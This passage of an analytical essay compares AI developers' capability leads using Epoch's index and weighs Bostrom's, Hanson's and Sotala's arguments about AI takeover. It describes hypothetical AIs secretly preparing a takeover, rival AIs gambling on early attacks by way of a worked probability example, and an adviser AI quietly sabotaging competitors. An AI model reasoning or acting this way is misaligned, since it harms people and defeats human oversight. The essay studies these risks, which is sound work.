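Researchers can now measure how far apart AI developers are. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026. None of them held it for 100 days, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

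A developer can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months. Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small, so a change at the top can look more important than it is. In Epoch's June data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A newer ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses a different index, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in early September.

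The leading AI models are only months ahead of the rest. People could defend themselves against a leading AI with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test of catching up. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

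The true gaps may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders might never have tested an AI that was secretly preparing to take over, as in Bostrom's scenario.

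None of these leads looks decisive, but Bostrom would not expect them to be. Leads of a few months to a year are within the range he found in earlier technology races, and he argues that they become dangerous only when progress speeds up.

### The same lag at ten times the pace

Scores at the top of Epoch's index have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A developer 3.5 months behind the leader, which is midway between Epoch's two main estimates for open-weight models, would therefore be behind by

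15 × 3.5/12 ≈ 4 points

If progress became ten times as fast and the developer was still 3.5 months behind, the gap would be about 44 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three and a half years apart.

The example assumes that the lag stays the same in months. If followers also progressed ten times as fast and the lag shrank to a tenth, or about eleven days, the gap would still be 4 points. Hanson's argument suggests this would happen, because competitors would have similar AI researchers and could copy one another. Bostrom's suggests that the leader would keep its best AI to itself, in which case the lag might even grow. Some of the lag also comes from work that faster thinking wouldn't speed up much, such as building data centres.

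The index summarises test results rather than measuring power, and nobody knows what a 44-point lead would allow an AI to do to an opponent with more computers, more money and an army. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, but we can't infer from this whether a government advised by it would defeat one advised by GPT-4.

A tenfold increase in pace is also a large assumption. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part II of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts a similar speedup, with hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers fitting a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. But AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and the researchers would have to share the computers that large experiments need. Even if they thought much faster, experiments would therefore limit their progress, as in biology.

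AI systems have already taken over part of this research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it, so the figure is less reliable than an outside count would be. Even so, this is a very fast rise in the share of the effort that comes from the AI itself, which matters most in Bostrom's equation.

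Progress on Epoch's index had not sped up much by spring 2026. The top score rose by 11 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. This does not rule out a feedback loop, because much of the growth in Claude's share came later, and research takes time to appear in a finished model. A large effect would not be likely yet either. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. The index would show a strong feedback loop if its yearly gain doubled and then kept growing, but that has not happened so far.

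### A smaller lead could still be catastrophic

A world in which no AI gets far ahead may still be unsafe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that the debate has focused too much on world domination. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as a level of technology and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning one that could kill ten million people or more. An AI could cause such a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by destroying civilisation and itself along with it.

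An AI would not need to be superintelligent to have such an advantage. Sotala thinks one or two *crucial capabilities* might be enough, such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. A person of ordinary intelligence could already start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal. The skill an AI would need depends on the defences it faced, so better protection against engineered diseases, for example, would raise the level at which an AI became dangerous. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the post summarises, he says these capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. His argument avoids Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, because the AI would have to excel only at the dangerous ones.

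Close competition might also lead an AI to attack sooner. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI waits until it is strong enough to win. Sotala points out that an AI with rivals may not be able to wait. For example, it might have a 10 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 40 per cent chance if it prepares for another year, but face an 80 per cent chance that a rival acts first and shuts it out. Waiting would then give it a 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, chance of success, so it does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Sotala imagines a series of such attempts by "desperate" AIs, each doing enormous damage before people contain it. The disorder could make it harder for people to cooperate against the next attempt.

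This argument assumes that the AIs have goals worth such a gamble and expect their rivals to act against them. An AI with modest aims, or one that expected to be left running, might prefer to cooperate. Rival AIs could also warn people about one another or help defend against an attack. A lead of only seven weeks makes it harder for an AI to take over the world, but it would also give the AI less time to wait for a better chance.

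In some of Sotala's scenarios, an AI gains power without an attack. A company might give an AI control of its business because its competitors had done so, or because it trusted the system. An AI that was officially an adviser could make every important decision if its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In one example, an adviser AI guides the strategy of a powerful technology company and quietly sabotages other developers' projects until the company dominates the world. This AI starts with the company's money, staff and legal rights, so it needs a much smaller lead in intelligence than one that has to escape and begin with nothing.
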